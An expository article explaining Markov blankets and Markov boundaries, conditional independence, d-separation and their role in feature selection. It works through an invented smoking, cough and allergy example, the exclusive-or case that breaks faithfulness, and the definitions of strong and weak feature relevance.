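# Markov blankets in feature selection and in explaining a classifier's predictions

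## Conditional independence, Bayesian networks and a worked example

A Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables whose values, once known, make all remaining variables uninformative about it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl brought the term into the study of probabilistic networks in 1988, and machine-learning researchers have since used it in two ways. In feature selection, they look for the few columns of a data table that a predictive model needs. In explanation, they offer the blanket as the reason a trained model predicted what it did. Both uses rely on conditional independence and on a kind of graph that shows which variables are conditionally independent.

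### Features, target and prediction

The data form a table in which each row is a case, such as a patient, and each column holds one fact about every case. Wan, Gorantla and colleagues (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Markov Boundary*, describe the task as estimating a target Y from a table of candidate features X. Under standard assumptions, the Markov boundary is the smallest set of features that makes all the others redundant. When the target takes only a few values, often just yes and no, the task is classification.

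*Classification* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) treats the population behind such a table as one probability distribution over pairs (X, Y). A classifier is a function f that takes the features of a case and returns a guess, Ŷ = f(X). A learning algorithm builds f from training examples, which are rows with Y already filled in. Many classifiers first compute a score that estimates P(Y=1 | X=x), the probability of a "yes" given the features, and output 1 when the score passes a threshold. If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the best rule is to output 1 whenever the true probability exceeds one half.

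Y and Ŷ are different variables. Y is whether the patient has the disease, and Ŷ is whether the model outputs "disease" for that patient. A sick patient whom the model classifies as healthy has Y = 1 and Ŷ = 0. If the two were the same variable, accuracy, defined as P(Y = Ŷ), would always be 1. The word "label" can mean either one, and Barocas and colleagues use it for both.

### Conditional independence

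Two variables are independent when learning one of them leaves the probabilities of the other where they were. Conditional independence is the same relation for someone who already knows something. Y and A are independent given B when, once one knows B, learning A does not change the probabilities of Y:

P(Y | A, B) = P(Y | B)

for every combination of values of A and B that can occur. B may be a single variable or a whole set. An equivalent form, which Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020) give in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, is P(Y, A | B) = P(Y | B) × P(A | B). It makes plain that the relation is symmetric: if A is uninformative about Y given B, then Y is uninformative about A given B.

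A claim of independence has to specify B, because learning more can make dependent variables independent or independent variables dependent. The garden that Pearl (2009) describes in *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models* shows both changes. The season affects whether it rains, and the owner sets the sprinkler in advance according to the season. To someone who doesn't know the season, a running sprinkler suggests a dry season and so makes rain less likely. Someone who knows the season learns nothing about rain from the sprinkler. If that person then finds the pavement wet, rain and the sprinkler become dependent again, because if the sprinkler was off, the water probably came from rain.

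### Bayesian networks

A complete description of n yes-or-no variables lists one probability for each combination of values. The list has 2ⁿ entries (Schlüter, 2011, *A survey on independence-based Markov networks learning*), so thirty variables need more than a billion. Independences among the variables make a shorter description possible.

A Bayesian network records conditional independences in a directed acyclic graph. The nodes are variables, some of them joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from S to Y, then S is a parent of Y and Y is a child of S. A node's descendants are its children, their children and so on, and two parents of the same child are spouses. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The probability of a complete case is the product of the matching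 entry from each table.

Take six yes-or-no variables, arranged like this:

G → S → Y → C ← A, and C → V

G is exposure to cigarette advertising, S is smoking, Y is the disease, C is a cough, A is an allergy and V is a visit to the clinic. Y is the target and the other five are features. The product is

P(G, S, Y, A, C, V) = P(G) × P(S | G) × P(Y | S) × P(A) × P(C | Y, A) × P(V | C)

which takes twelve numbers, where the full list would have 64 entries. Seven of the twelve matter for what follows. The disease strikes 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers: P(Y=1 | S=1) = 0.3 and P(Y=1 | S=0) = 0.1. One person in five has the allergy, so P(A=1) = 0.2. The chance of a cough depends on both of its causes:

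| Disease (Y) | Allergy (A) | Probability of a cough |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.95 |
| yes | no | 0.80 |
| no | yes | 0.60 |
| no | no | 0.10 |

These numbers are invented, but the structure of the example is familiar. *LUCAS and LUCAP*, which describes a toy lung-cancer dataset, has a network in which smoking leads to lung cancer, and lung cancer and allergy both lead to coughing. In that network, the probability of coughing is about 0.13 with neither cause, 0.65 with allergy alone, 0.77 with cancer alone and 0.999 with both. These probabilities also have no biological meaning, according to the description.

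The arrows in this example represent causes, but the mathematics doesn't require them to. As Pearl explains, a directed acyclic graph can represent independence assumptions along any ordering of the variables, causal or not, and different graphs can represent the same assumptions. Reversing the arrow between advertising and smoking, so that smoking leads people to see advertisements, doesn't change the independences the graph implies. No amount of data on these six variables could therefore distinguish the two graphs without outside help, such as an experiment or knowledge of which came first.

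### Chains, forks and colliders

To find which independences a graph implies, one looks at the paths between two variables. A path is any route that visits no node twice, whichever way its arrows point. Kyrimi and colleagues call the three possible arrangements at an intermediate node serial, diverging and converging connections, though they are more commonly called chains, forks and colliders.

In a chain such as G → S → Y, influence passes through the middle node. Advertising is evidence about disease because people who see more of it are more likely to smoke. Once we know whether the patient smokes, advertising adds no evidence, because a smoker's risk is 0.3 with or without the advertisements. The chain Y → C → V works the same way. A clinic visit is evidence of disease only through the cough, so it adds nothing once we know whether the patient has a cough.

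In a fork, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. The six variables contain no fork, but the network in *LUCAS and LUCAP* does, with arrows from smoking to yellow fingers and from smoking to lung cancer. About 95% of smokers in that network have yellow fingers, compared with about 23% of non-smokers. Knowing that someone has yellow fingers therefore raises the probability of lung cancer, unless one already knows whether the person smokes. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, stress that a chain in either direction and a fork encode the same independence, so no independence test can distinguish them.

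The collider, Y → C ← A, behaves the opposite way. Disease and allergy are independent, but they become dependent once one learns whether the patient coughs. Learning about a descendant of the cough, such as a clinic visit, has a similar effect because a visit is evidence of a cough.

The rule that puts these cases together is d-separation, where the d stands for "directional". A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of two things is true of it:

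- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Z;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Z d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. One blocking node is enough to block a path, even if every other node on it is open. Allergy and advertising have only one path between them, A → C ← Y ← S ← G. When nothing is known, the collider at C blocks it. If we learn that the patient coughs, the path opens, and whether the patient has an allergy becomes very weak evidence about how much cigarette advertising the patient has seen. If we also learn whether the patient smokes, S blocks the path again.

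The graphical rule is useful because Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013) connect it to probabilities with a theorem in *d-Separation*. If Z d-separates two variables in the graph, they are independent given Z in every distribution that the graph can represent. If Z does not d-separate them, they are dependent given Z in at least one such distribution. Pearl adds that they are dependent in almost all of them, since independence along an open path requires precisely tuned probabilities. A reader cannot rule out the exceptions from the graph alone. Geiger and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds every variable d-separated from a given one in time proportional to the number of arrows.

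### The disease probabilities

How probable is the disease for a patient whose smoking, cough and allergy are all on record? Bayes's rule gives the answer. In the product formula the factors for smoking and for allergy are the same whether or not the patient is ill, so they cancel, and two factors remain: how common the disease is among people with this smoking status, and how well the disease would account for the cough or its absence. Write s, c and a for the patient's recorded values. Then

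P(Y=1 | s, c, a) = P(c | Y=1, a) × P(Y=1 | s) ÷ [P(c | Y=1, a) × P(Y=1 | s) + P(c | Y=0, a) × P(Y=0 | s)]

For a smoker with a cough and no allergy, the term for disease is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 and the term for no disease is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. The probability of disease is therefore 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07), or 0.774. The same method gives the probabilities for the other seven combinations.

| Smoker (S) | Cough (C) | Allergy (A) | Term for disease | Term for no disease | Probability of disease |
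|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 0.240 | 0.070 | 0.774 |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.285 | 0.420 | 0.404 |
| yes | no | no | 0.060 | 0.630 | 0.087 |
| yes | no | yes | 0.015 | 0.280 | 0.051 |
| no | yes | no | 0.080 | 0.090 | 0.471 |
| no | yes | yes | 0.095 | 0.540 | 0.150 |
| no | no | no | 0.020 | 0.810 | 0.024 |
| no | no | yes | 0.005 | 0.360 | 0.014 |

The probability of disease is above one half only in the first row. A classifier that used these probabilities to minimise its errors would therefore output "disease" only for coughing smokers without an allergy. About 23% of the patients in that row are healthy, so they have Ŷ = 1 and Y = 0. Coughing non-smokers without an allergy all get Ŷ = 0, although 47% of them are ill.

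### Explaining away

The first two rows differ only in the allergy, and the probability of disease falls from 0.774 in the first to 0.404 in the second, even though neither the allergy nor the disease affects the other. If we don't condition on the cough, a smoker's risk of disease is 0.3 with or without an allergy.

The cough connects disease and allergy. A smoker's probability of disease starts at 0.3. When the doctor hears a cough and knows nothing about allergies, it rises to 0.640, because disease is a plausible cause of the cough. If the patient then turns out to have an allergy, the probability drops to 0.404, because the allergy could also have caused the cough. If the patient turns out not to have one, the main alternative cause is ruled out and the probability rises to 0.774. This pattern is called "explaining away". It need not be total. Here 0.404 is still above 0.3, so the cough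 remains some evidence of disease even in a smoker with an allergy.

A cough is weaker evidence of sickness when the patient has an allergy. Without an allergy, a cough is eight times as probable in a sick patient as in a healthy one (0.8 against 0.1). With an allergy, it is only about 1.6 times as probable (0.95 against 0.6), because allergic people often cough even when they aren't sick.

People seem to reason this way without arithmetic. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) asked subjects about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house and may have a cold or an allergy to cats. Most subjects judged a cold less likely once Harry noticed small paw-prints on the furniture. They judged it more likely again once he heard a small dog barking in the next room, because the dog accounted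 for the prints.

Once a collider is observed, learning that one of its causes is present can lower the probability of the other, raise it or leave it unchanged. Henrion and Druzdzel prove an exact condition for which of these happens when the two causes are independent beforehand. They compare two products: the probability of the effect with both causes present times its probability with neither, and its probability with the first cause alone times its probability with the second alone. If the first product is smaller, each cause makes the other less probable. In the disease example the products are 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095 and 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so in someone with a cough, finding an allergy makes the disease less probable, and vice versa. If the first product is larger, each cause makes the other more probable. In their example, fire needs both fuel and a spark, so for someone who has seen smoke,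 finding fuel can be a reason to expect a spark. If the products are equal, the causes remain independent after the effect is observed, even though the path between them is open. Pearl considers such an exact balance unlikely in practice.

Statisticians call this pattern selection bias or Berkson's paradox, and it can be present in a dataset before feature selection begins. Pearl gives the example of a graduate school that admits students for either high grades or exceptional musical talent. Among its students, the two are negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the general population. Patient records can have the same bias. Suppose that everyone with a cough goes to the clinic and nobody else does. Among smokers in the clinic's records, 77% of those without an allergy and 40% of those with one would have the disease, while among all smokers in town the rate is 30% in both groups.

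## What a Markov blanket and a Markov boundary are

A doctor who knows whether a patient smokes, coughs and has an allergy learns nothing more about a disease from whether the patient has seen cigarette advertising or visited the clinic. Smoking, cough and allergy therefore form a Markov blanket of the disease. They also form a Markov boundary, because the doctor would lose information by ignoring any one of the three.

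### Definitions

Let X be the set of all features and M some subset of it. M is a Markov blanket of Y if Y is independent of all the features outside M, given the features in M:

P(Y | X) = P(Y | M)

for every combination of feature values that can occur. A Markov boundary is a Markov blanket that contains no smaller blanket. The features outside M have to be uninformative "taken together as a single set-valued variable", as Margaritis puts it in *Toward Provably Correct Feature Selection in Arbitrary Domains*. Checking them one at a time isn't enough, since two features can be informative jointly when neither is informative alone.

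Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, defines the blanket and the boundary separately, but later authors have not always distinguished them. Liu and Liu (2018), in *Markov Blanket and Markov Boundary of Multiple Variables*, follow Pearl. Schlüter uses "Markov blanket" for the minimal set, and so do Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*. The abbreviation MB means the boundary in Liu and Liu's paper and the blanket in Li and colleagues' paper. A target usually has many blankets, so an author who writes about "the" Markov blanket of a variable probably means the boundary.

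### Adding features to a blanket

Any set of features that contains a blanket is itself a blanket. This follows from weak union, one of four rules that hold in every probability distribution, according to *Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989). If Y is independent of two sets of features, Q and W, taken together, given M, then weak union makes Y independent of Q given M and W. By assumption, P(Y | M, Q, W) = P(Y | M). W alone is then also uninformative about Y given M, so P(Y | M, W) = P(Y | M). Therefore P(Y | M, Q, W) = P(Y | M, W), which means that Q adds no information about Y once M and W are known.

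Let M be a blanket, W the features to add and Q the remaining features. Then M and W together are also a blanket. In the disease example, {S, C, A} is a blanket, so it remains one after adding G, V or both.

If M is a blanket, no combination of outside facts adds information about the target once M is known, so learning some of them can't make the others informative. This is consistent with explaining away, in which learning about a cough makes the allergy informative about the disease to a doctor who previously knew only about smoking. That can happen because {S} is not a blanket, since the cough itself is informative about the disease in someone whose smoking status is known.

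Because of the same property, we can check that a blanket M is minimal by trying to remove each feature on its own. If M contained a smaller blanket, adding back all but one of the missing features would still give a blanket. It also follows that every target has a boundary. The full feature set is a blanket, since no features lie outside it. If we keep removing single features as long as the rest still form a blanket, the set left when no more can be removed is a boundary. The boundary can be empty, as *Uncovering Meanings of Embeddings via Partial Orthogonality* (2023) points out. This happens when Y is independent of all the features jointly.

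### The parents, children and spouses

In any Bayesian network, a node's parents, children and spouses form a Markov blanket of that node. Pearl and colleagues derive this from d-separation. To conclude that this set is also the Markov boundary, one usually assumes faithfulness, meaning that every conditional independence in the distribution follows from the graph by d-separation. Under that assumption, the set is the node's only Markov boundary, a theorem that Peña, Nilsson and colleagues (2006) state in *Towards Scalable and Data Efficient Learning of Markov Boundaries*.

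**{S, C, A} is a blanket.** In the earlier calculation of the disease probabilities, every factor without Y cancelled. If we add advertising and the clinic visit to the patient's record, the factors that involve them also cancel, because none of them contains Y. The remaining factors, P(Y | S) and P(C | Y, A), involve only the features S, C and A. A coughing smoker without an allergy therefore has a disease probability of 0.774, whatever advertisements they have seen and whether or not they have been to the clinic.

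The cancellation works in every Bayesian network and doesn't require faithfulness. Y appears in its own probability table, with its parents, and in each child's table, with the child and the child's other parents. The variables that share a table with Y are therefore exactly its parents, children and spouses.

**No feature can be removed.** The probability of disease is 0.774 for smokers who cough and have no allergy. It is 0.471 for patients who differ only in not smoking (S), 0.087 for those who differ only in not coughing (C), and 0.404 for those who differ only in having an allergy (A), so all three features have to stay. When the probabilities are unknown, the same conclusion follows from faithfulness, under which an open path always means dependence. An arrow joins Y to each parent and child, and no set of variables can block it. A spouse has an open path to Y through their common child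 whenever that child is in the set.

**There is no other boundary.** Suppose some blanket didn't contain smoking (S). Adding the other missing features would leave it a blanket, so {G, C, A, V} would be a blanket, and smoking would be uninformative to someone who knew those four features. But by the first step, the probability for a coughing patient without an allergy is either 0.471 or 0.774, depending on smoking status. Every blanket must therefore contain S, and the same argument applies to C and A. Since every blanket contains {S, C, A}, no other blanket is minimal.

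In *On the Boundary Between Qualitative and Quantitative Measures of Causal Effects*, Wang and Wang (2017) call a feature essential if it remains informative about the target Y when all other features are known. They prove that Y has a unique boundary exactly when the essential features form a blanket.

The theorem requires a graph to which the distribution is faithful, and a correct graph is not always enough. Pearl and colleagues describe how to build a Bayesian network from any ordering of the variables, by giving each variable as parents a minimal set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. They warn that a variable's parents, children and spouses in such a network may include more than its Markov boundary.

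For example, the order V, Y, C, A, S, G puts the disease right after the clinic visit, and the disease depends on the visit, so the network has an arrow V → Y. The cough then gets V and Y as parents, the allergy gets Y and C, smoking gets Y, and advertising gets S. This network represents the same distribution as the original one, but the parents, children and spouses of Y are now V, C, A and S, a blanket in which the visit is superfluous. The distribution isn't faithful to this graph because an arrow joins V and Y even though they are independent given the cough.

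### Parents, neighbours and correlated features

It is easy to confuse the boundary with three other sets of features. In the disease example, all four sets are different:

| Set | Members |
|---|---|
| Markov boundary of Y | S, C, A |
| Parents of Y | S |
| Features one arrow away from Y | S, C |
| Features that are dependent on Y when nothing else is known | G, S, C, V |

Given its parents, which are its direct causes when the arrows represent causes, a variable is independent of everything except its descendants. The descendants are also evidence about the variable, so a Markov blanket generally needs more than the parents. For example, a doctor who knows that a patient smokes should still consider the patient's cough when making a diagnosis.

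The features one arrow away still leave out the allergy, which helps prediction only by changing what a cough indicates. A classifier that minimises its errors using only smoking and cough would output "disease" for every coughing smoker, although about 60% of coughing smokers with an allergy are healthy.

Distance in the graph doesn't determine which variables are in the boundary either. Advertising, allergy and the clinic visit are all two arrows away from the disease, but only the allergy is in the boundary. The boundary is the set of Y's neighbours in the moral graph, which is made by joining every pair of parents that share a child and then dropping the arrowheads. Yu notes in the lecture slides *Bayesian Networks* that these neighbours are Y's parents, children and spouses.

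Unlike the allergy, advertising and the clinic visit are each informative about the disease on their own, but neither adds information once smoking status and the cough are known. Ranking features by their correlation with the target would therefore place both above the allergy.

### When the boundary is unique

Suppose again that everyone with a cough goes to the clinic and nobody else does. The columns for C and V are then identical, so either can replace the other. Both {S, C, A} and {S, V, A} are boundaries, so the disease no longer has a unique one.

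A condition called the intersection property rules this out. Let Q, W and Z be any sets of features, and suppose that Q is uninformative about Y given Z and W, and that W is uninformative about Y given Z and Q. The property holds if Q and W together are then always uninformative about Y given Z alone. It fails for the identical columns, because the cough adds nothing about the disease once the visit is known, and vice versa, but the two together reveal a lot about it.

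The intersection property guarantees that the boundary is unique. Suppose Y had two boundaries. Let Z be the features they share, Q the features only in the first, and R all the features outside the first. Since the first boundary is a blanket, R is uninformative about Y given Z and Q. Z and R together contain the second boundary, so they also form a blanket, and Q is uninformative given Z and R. By the intersection property, Q and R together are uninformative given Z. Z is therefore a blanket smaller than the first boundary, which contradicts the first boundary's minimality.

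A distribution has the intersection property if it is strictly positive, meaning that every combination of values has a probability above zero. With Z held fixed, the combinations of values of Q and W can be drawn as squares on a grid. If Q is uninformative about Y given W, and W is uninformative given Q, then a step that changes only one of them leaves the probability of Y unchanged. When every square is possible, such steps lead from any square to any other, so the probability of Y is the same everywhere. With the identical columns, only two squares are possible, "cough and visit" and "no cough and no visit", and moving between them requires changing both Q and W at once.

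Strict positivity is a stronger condition than necessary, since the intersection property still holds when a few squares of the grid are missing, if a route around them exists. *Markov Boundary Discovery with Ridge Regularized Linear Models* (2015) likewise states that the property holds for continuous variables if the density is continuous and lines parallel to the axes connect the region where it is positive. The disease example is strictly positive as long as none of its twelve probabilities is 0 or 1.

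Even the intersection property is stronger than necessary for a unique boundary. Liu and Liu prove that it fails exactly when two sets of variables are interchangeable as evidence about some third set, and that the boundary of Y is unique if no such pair exists for Y itself. Suppose a hospital records height in both centimetres and inches, and neither height nor weight has any bearing on the disease. The intersection property fails because the two height columns are interchangeable as evidence about weight, but the disease still has only one boundary.

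Faithfulness implies the intersection property and therefore a unique Markov boundary. It is stronger than the intersection property, and it also lets us read the boundary's members from the graph. Strict positivity does not imply faithfulness.

### The exclusive-or of two coins

If X₁ and X₂ are the results of two fair coin tosses, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, then Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂. This example is probably the best-known violation of faithfulness, according to *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026).

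*Contrasting with Symile* (2024) works through the probabilities. The coins differ in two of the four equally likely outcomes, so P(Y=1) = 0.5. If the first coin lands heads, Y is 1 only if the second lands tails, so the probability is still 0.5. Each coin alone is therefore independent of Y, even though the two together determine it. In the graph X₁ → Y ← X₂, an arrow joins each coin to Y, so the graph implies neither independence, and faithfulness fails.

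The boundary is still {X₁, X₂}, the parents of Y. Given one coin, the other moves the probability of Y from 0.5 to 0 or 1, so neither can be removed. The conclusion of the graphical theorem can therefore hold without faithfulness. But testing one feature at a time fails to find the boundary, because each coin alone gives no information about Y.

The example also shows why a blanket must make the outside features jointly uninformative about the target. Schlüter's definition requires only that each outside variable, taken separately, be independent of the target given the blanket. The empty set would then be the blanket of Y here, even though the two coins together determine Y. Schlüter applies the definition to distributions whose independences match an undirected graph exactly, and for those the two definitions agree.

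The problem remains when Y is noisy. If Y comes out wrong 10% of the time, every combination of the three values is possible, so the distribution is strictly positive and the boundary is unique, but each coin is still independent of Y. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) adds a switch to the noisy version, and the coins matter only when the switch is on. With 10% noise, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.1 when the switch is off and 0.5 when it is on. Knowing only one coin doesn't change either probability. When the switch is on, knowing both coins changes the probability to 0.9 or 0.1. All three features belong to the boundary, but a search that adds one informative feature at a time would stop after finding the switch.

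The pattern is harder to detect with more variables. Margaritis uses four variables related by parity, the extension of exclusive-or to more than two inputs. The boundary of the first variable is the other three. Each of those three is independent of the first variable unless both of the others are known.

Features outside the boundary can be much more strongly correlated with the target Y than features inside it. In one of Wang and Wang's simulations, Y copies the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂ 80% of the time and otherwise copies X₃ or X₄. Two other features, X₉ and X₁₀, match the exclusive-or 95% of the time, so they are strongly correlated with Y, while X₁ and X₂ are each independent of it. Yet the unique boundary is {X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄}, because X₁ and X₂ together determine the exclusive-or exactly and X₉ and X₁₀ only approximate it.

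Such cases may be rare. Peña proves that, for a family of graphs that includes directed acyclic graphs, almost all strictly positive discrete distributions that factorise according to a graph are faithful to it. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery* also concedes that parity relationships may not be common in nature. But "almost all" refers to probabilities that nobody chose on purpose, and people do build systems with exact parity. For example, the state of a hallway light with a switch at each end is the exclusive-or of the two switches.

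### The boundary depends on the recorded columns

A Markov boundary depends on which features are available. The same target can therefore have different boundaries in tables that contain different features, even when the same process generated the data. *Efficient Bayesian network structure learning via local Markov boundary search* (2021) writes MB(X; S) for the boundary of a variable X within a set S.

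Suppose that the hospital doesn't record coughs, and that 70% of people with a cough go to the clinic, compared with 10% of people without one. The visit is now the best available evidence of a cough. Among smokers without an allergy, the probability of disease is 0.608 for those who went to the clinic and 0.176 for those who didn't. The cough was stronger evidence, with probabilities of 0.774 for those who had one and 0.087 for those who didn't. The allergy still matters because it could also have caused the cough that led to the visit. Among smokers who went to the clinic, having an allergy lowers the probability of disease from 0.608 to 0.384. The boundary is therefore {S, V, A}.

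Losing a column can also shrink the boundary. If the hospital records neither coughs nor clinic visits, the allergy drops out because there is no recorded effect for it to explain, and the boundary is {S}. If the hospital records everything except smoking, advertising replaces it and the boundary is {G, C, A}.

Adding a column to the data can remove another from the Markov boundary. Suppose smoking causes the disease only through tar in the lungs, and the hospital starts to measure the tar. Smoking then leaves the boundary, although it still causes the disease. When a missing column is a common cause of several recorded variables, the boundary can also include variables other than the parents, children and spouses, as Triantafillou, Jabbari and Cooper explain in *Causal Markov Boundaries*.

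## Why the boundary is called the minimal sufficient feature set

Many researchers regard the Markov boundary as the ideal feature set for prediction. Yu, Liu and Li (2018), in *A Unified View of Causal and Non-causal Feature Selection*, call it "the theoretically optimal feature set for classification". They credit Koller and Sahami's *Toward Optimal Feature Selection* (1996) with introducing Markov blankets to feature selection. A feature set is sufficient if it keeps all the information about the target in the full set of features, and minimal if removing any one feature would make it insufficient.

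The case for the boundary has three premises:

1. The boundary preserves P(Y | X), the probabilities of the target given the full table.
2. A predictor that minimises its expected loss needs nothing from the features except P(Y | X).
3. Removing any feature from the boundary loses information about Y.

The usual conclusion is that the boundary is the best feature set, because nothing larger improves on it and nothing smaller does as well.

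The first premise is the definition of a blanket, and the third follows from the definition of a boundary, but the second needs an argument. A loss function assigns a penalty L(y, a) to the output a when the target is y. For a case with features x, the expected penalty is the sum of P(y | x) × L(y, a) over all possible values of y. The features affect this sum only through the probabilities P(y | x), so two patients with the same probabilities have the same best output.

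All three premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A predictor needs at most P(Y | X), and for some purposes it needs less, so losing information doesn't always make predictions worse. The argument also works only for a predictor that can make full use of the probabilities, which many learning algorithms cannot do.

### A proof for squared error

Wan and colleagues prove a version of the claim for numerical targets and squared error, where an output a costs (Y − a)². The best output is then the mean of Y given the features. Write B for the boundary, M for any set of features and X_M for their values. The lowest expected loss that a predictor can reach with M is

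R*(M) = E[(Y − E[Y | X_M])²]

where E stands for the average over the population. M is sufficient in this sense if R*(M) is as low as it is for the full table.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the boundary is sufficient and every sufficient set contains it. The assumptions are that the distribution is faithful to a directed acyclic graph, that every combination of feature values within their ranges is possible, and that each boundary feature affects the mean of Y for some values of the others.

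**The boundary is sufficient.** Once we know the boundary features X_B, the other features don't change the probabilities of Y, so E[Y | X] = E[Y | X_B]. A model that uses only the boundary features can therefore reach the same loss as one that uses all the features.

**Any other set costs more unless it gives the same mean.** The error of the best predictor that uses M has two parts:

Y − E[Y | X_M] = (Y − E[Y | X]) + (E[Y | X] − E[Y | X_M])

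The first part is noise that no function of the features can predict, so it is uncorrelated with the second part, which is a function of the features. When we square the sum and take the average, the cross term vanishes, leaving

R*(M) = R*(B) + E[(E[Y | X_B] − E[Y | X_M])²]

The last term is the error added by using M instead of the boundary. It is zero only if the two means are equal for practically every case.

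**A sufficient set can't omit a boundary feature.** Suppose M lacks some boundary feature but the two means still agree. The values of M then determine the mean of Y. Since every combination of values is possible, the missing feature can change while everything in M stays the same, and the mean doesn't change. This contradicts the assumption that each boundary feature affects the mean.

One of the assumptions, that no boundary feature is useless for the mean, is already close to the theorem's conclusion. The proof adds that no features outside the boundary can replace a boundary feature. That step fails if every patient with a cough goes to the clinic and nobody else does, because the clinic visit can then replace the cough.

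The same reasoning applies to the disease example if Y is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest, because the mean of Y is then the probability of disease. Among smokers, the lowest possible mean squared error is 0.210 for a predictor that uses only smoking status. Adding the cough reduces it to 0.136, and adding the allergy as well reduces it to 0.124. Adding cigarette advertising and clinic visits can't reduce it further.

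### Koller and Sahami's criterion

Koller and Sahami measured the loss from dropping features without choosing a particular prediction task. They compared the probabilities of the target given the full table with its probabilities given only the selected features. For one case with feature values x, of which m are the selected ones, the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(x) = the sum over y of P(y | x) × log₂[P(y | x) ÷ P(y | m)]

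The criterion is the average of D(x) over the population, so common cases count for more than rare ones. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the average is zero exactly when the selected features form a Markov blanket.

Among smokers in the disease example, a doctor who keeps only the cough loses 0.04 bits on average, while one who keeps only the allergy loses 0.30 bits. Dropping the allergy too would lose no more, because an allergy is no evidence about the disease until the doctor knows about the cough.

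This average is also the increase in expected logarithmic loss, a common loss function, from using only the selected features. A predictor assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and its logarithmic loss is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it assigned to the outcome that occurred. If the true probabilities are P(y | x), using P(y | m) instead raises the expected loss by D(x). The criterion therefore plays the same role for logarithmic loss as the last term of Wan and colleagues' formula does for squared error.

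Koller and Sahami aim to eliminate a feature if it adds little or nothing to what the remaining features provide. Such features include those unrelated to the target and those that duplicate others. This goal is looser than finding the boundary because it allows small losses of information. A doctor could drop the allergy, for example, if losing 0.04 bits seemed acceptable. Computing the criterion exactly is impractical with many features because the number of combinations grows exponentially. Koller and Sahami therefore used an approximate algorithm, which, as Yu and colleagues point out, is not guaranteed to find the true boundary.

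### Strong and weak relevance

A second line of research asked what makes a single feature relevant. John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994) examined the existing definitions of relevance in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*. Kohavi and John (1997) developed this work further in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, where they argue that relevance comes in two degrees.

A feature is strongly relevant if it is informative about the target given all the other features. Wang and Wang call such a feature essential. A feature is weakly relevant if it isn't strongly relevant but is informative given some subset of the other features. Any other feature is irrelevant.

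Tsamardinos and Aliferis (2003), in *Towards Principled Feature Selection*, connected these definitions to Markov blankets. If the distribution is faithful to a Bayesian network, the strongly relevant features are exactly the boundary. Aliferis, Statnikov and colleagues (2010), in *Local Causal and Markov Blanket Induction for Causal Discovery and Feature Selection*, give the full correspondence, where a path may follow arrows in either direction:

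| Kind of feature | Informative about Y | Position in the graph | Disease example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly relevant | given all the other features | in the boundary | S, C, A |
| Weakly relevant | given some of the other features, but not all of them | outside the boundary, with a path to Y | G, V |
| Irrelevant | never | no path to Y | none |

A weakly relevant feature may be uninformative on its own. Suppose the hospital also records whether patients own a cat, and cats cause allergies. Owning a cat alone is no evidence about the disease, but it becomes evidence when a doctor hears a cough and doesn't know whether the patient has an allergy.

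Faithfulness is a stronger assumption than this result needs. *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* (Nilsson, Peña and colleagues, 2007) proves that the strongly relevant features are the boundary whenever every combination of feature values is possible. The result also follows from Wang and Wang's theorem, because the boundary is unique in such distributions. Nilsson and colleagues consider their condition more realistic than faithfulness because measurement noise usually makes every combination possible, while a faithful distribution can stop being faithful when some of its variables go unrecorded.

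The correspondence can fail in data without noise. In an example from Kohavi and John, Y is the exclusive-or of X₁ and X₂, and X₄ is always the opposite of X₂. X₁ is strongly relevant, but X₂ and X₄ are only weakly relevant because each makes the other redundant. Y therefore has two boundaries, {X₁, X₂} and {X₁, X₄}, and X₁, the only strongly relevant feature, is useless for predicting Y without X₂ or X₄.

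Kohavi and John doubt that such exact opposites are common, but they note that a common way of preparing data has a similar effect. To give a neural network a colour feature with four possible values, a programmer usually creates one column per colour and puts a 1 in the column that applies. Any three columns determine the fourth, so none of the four is strongly relevant, even if the colour completely determines the target. Keeping only strongly relevant features would therefore discard the colour.

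### The full table is sufficient too

The full feature set is also sufficient, so sufficiency can't be the reason for preferring the boundary. Wan and colleagues state the full set's sufficiency as a corollary of their theorem. Kohavi and John go further and remark that, in pure theory, "the question of which features to use is not of much interest". An extra feature can never make a predictor based on the true probabilities less accurate, because the predictor doesn't have to use it.

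The preference for a small set therefore needs another justification. Measuring features may cost money, a short list is easier to understand, and learning from a limited number of examples may be easier with fewer features.

If the boundary is unique, it is the cheapest sufficient set to measure, whatever each feature costs, because every other sufficient set contains the whole boundary plus other features. But a cheaper set that isn't sufficient may still be the better choice. In the disease example, the allergy test reduces the squared error among smokers only from 0.136 to 0.124, and a hospital could reasonably decide that this improvement isn't worth the price of the test.

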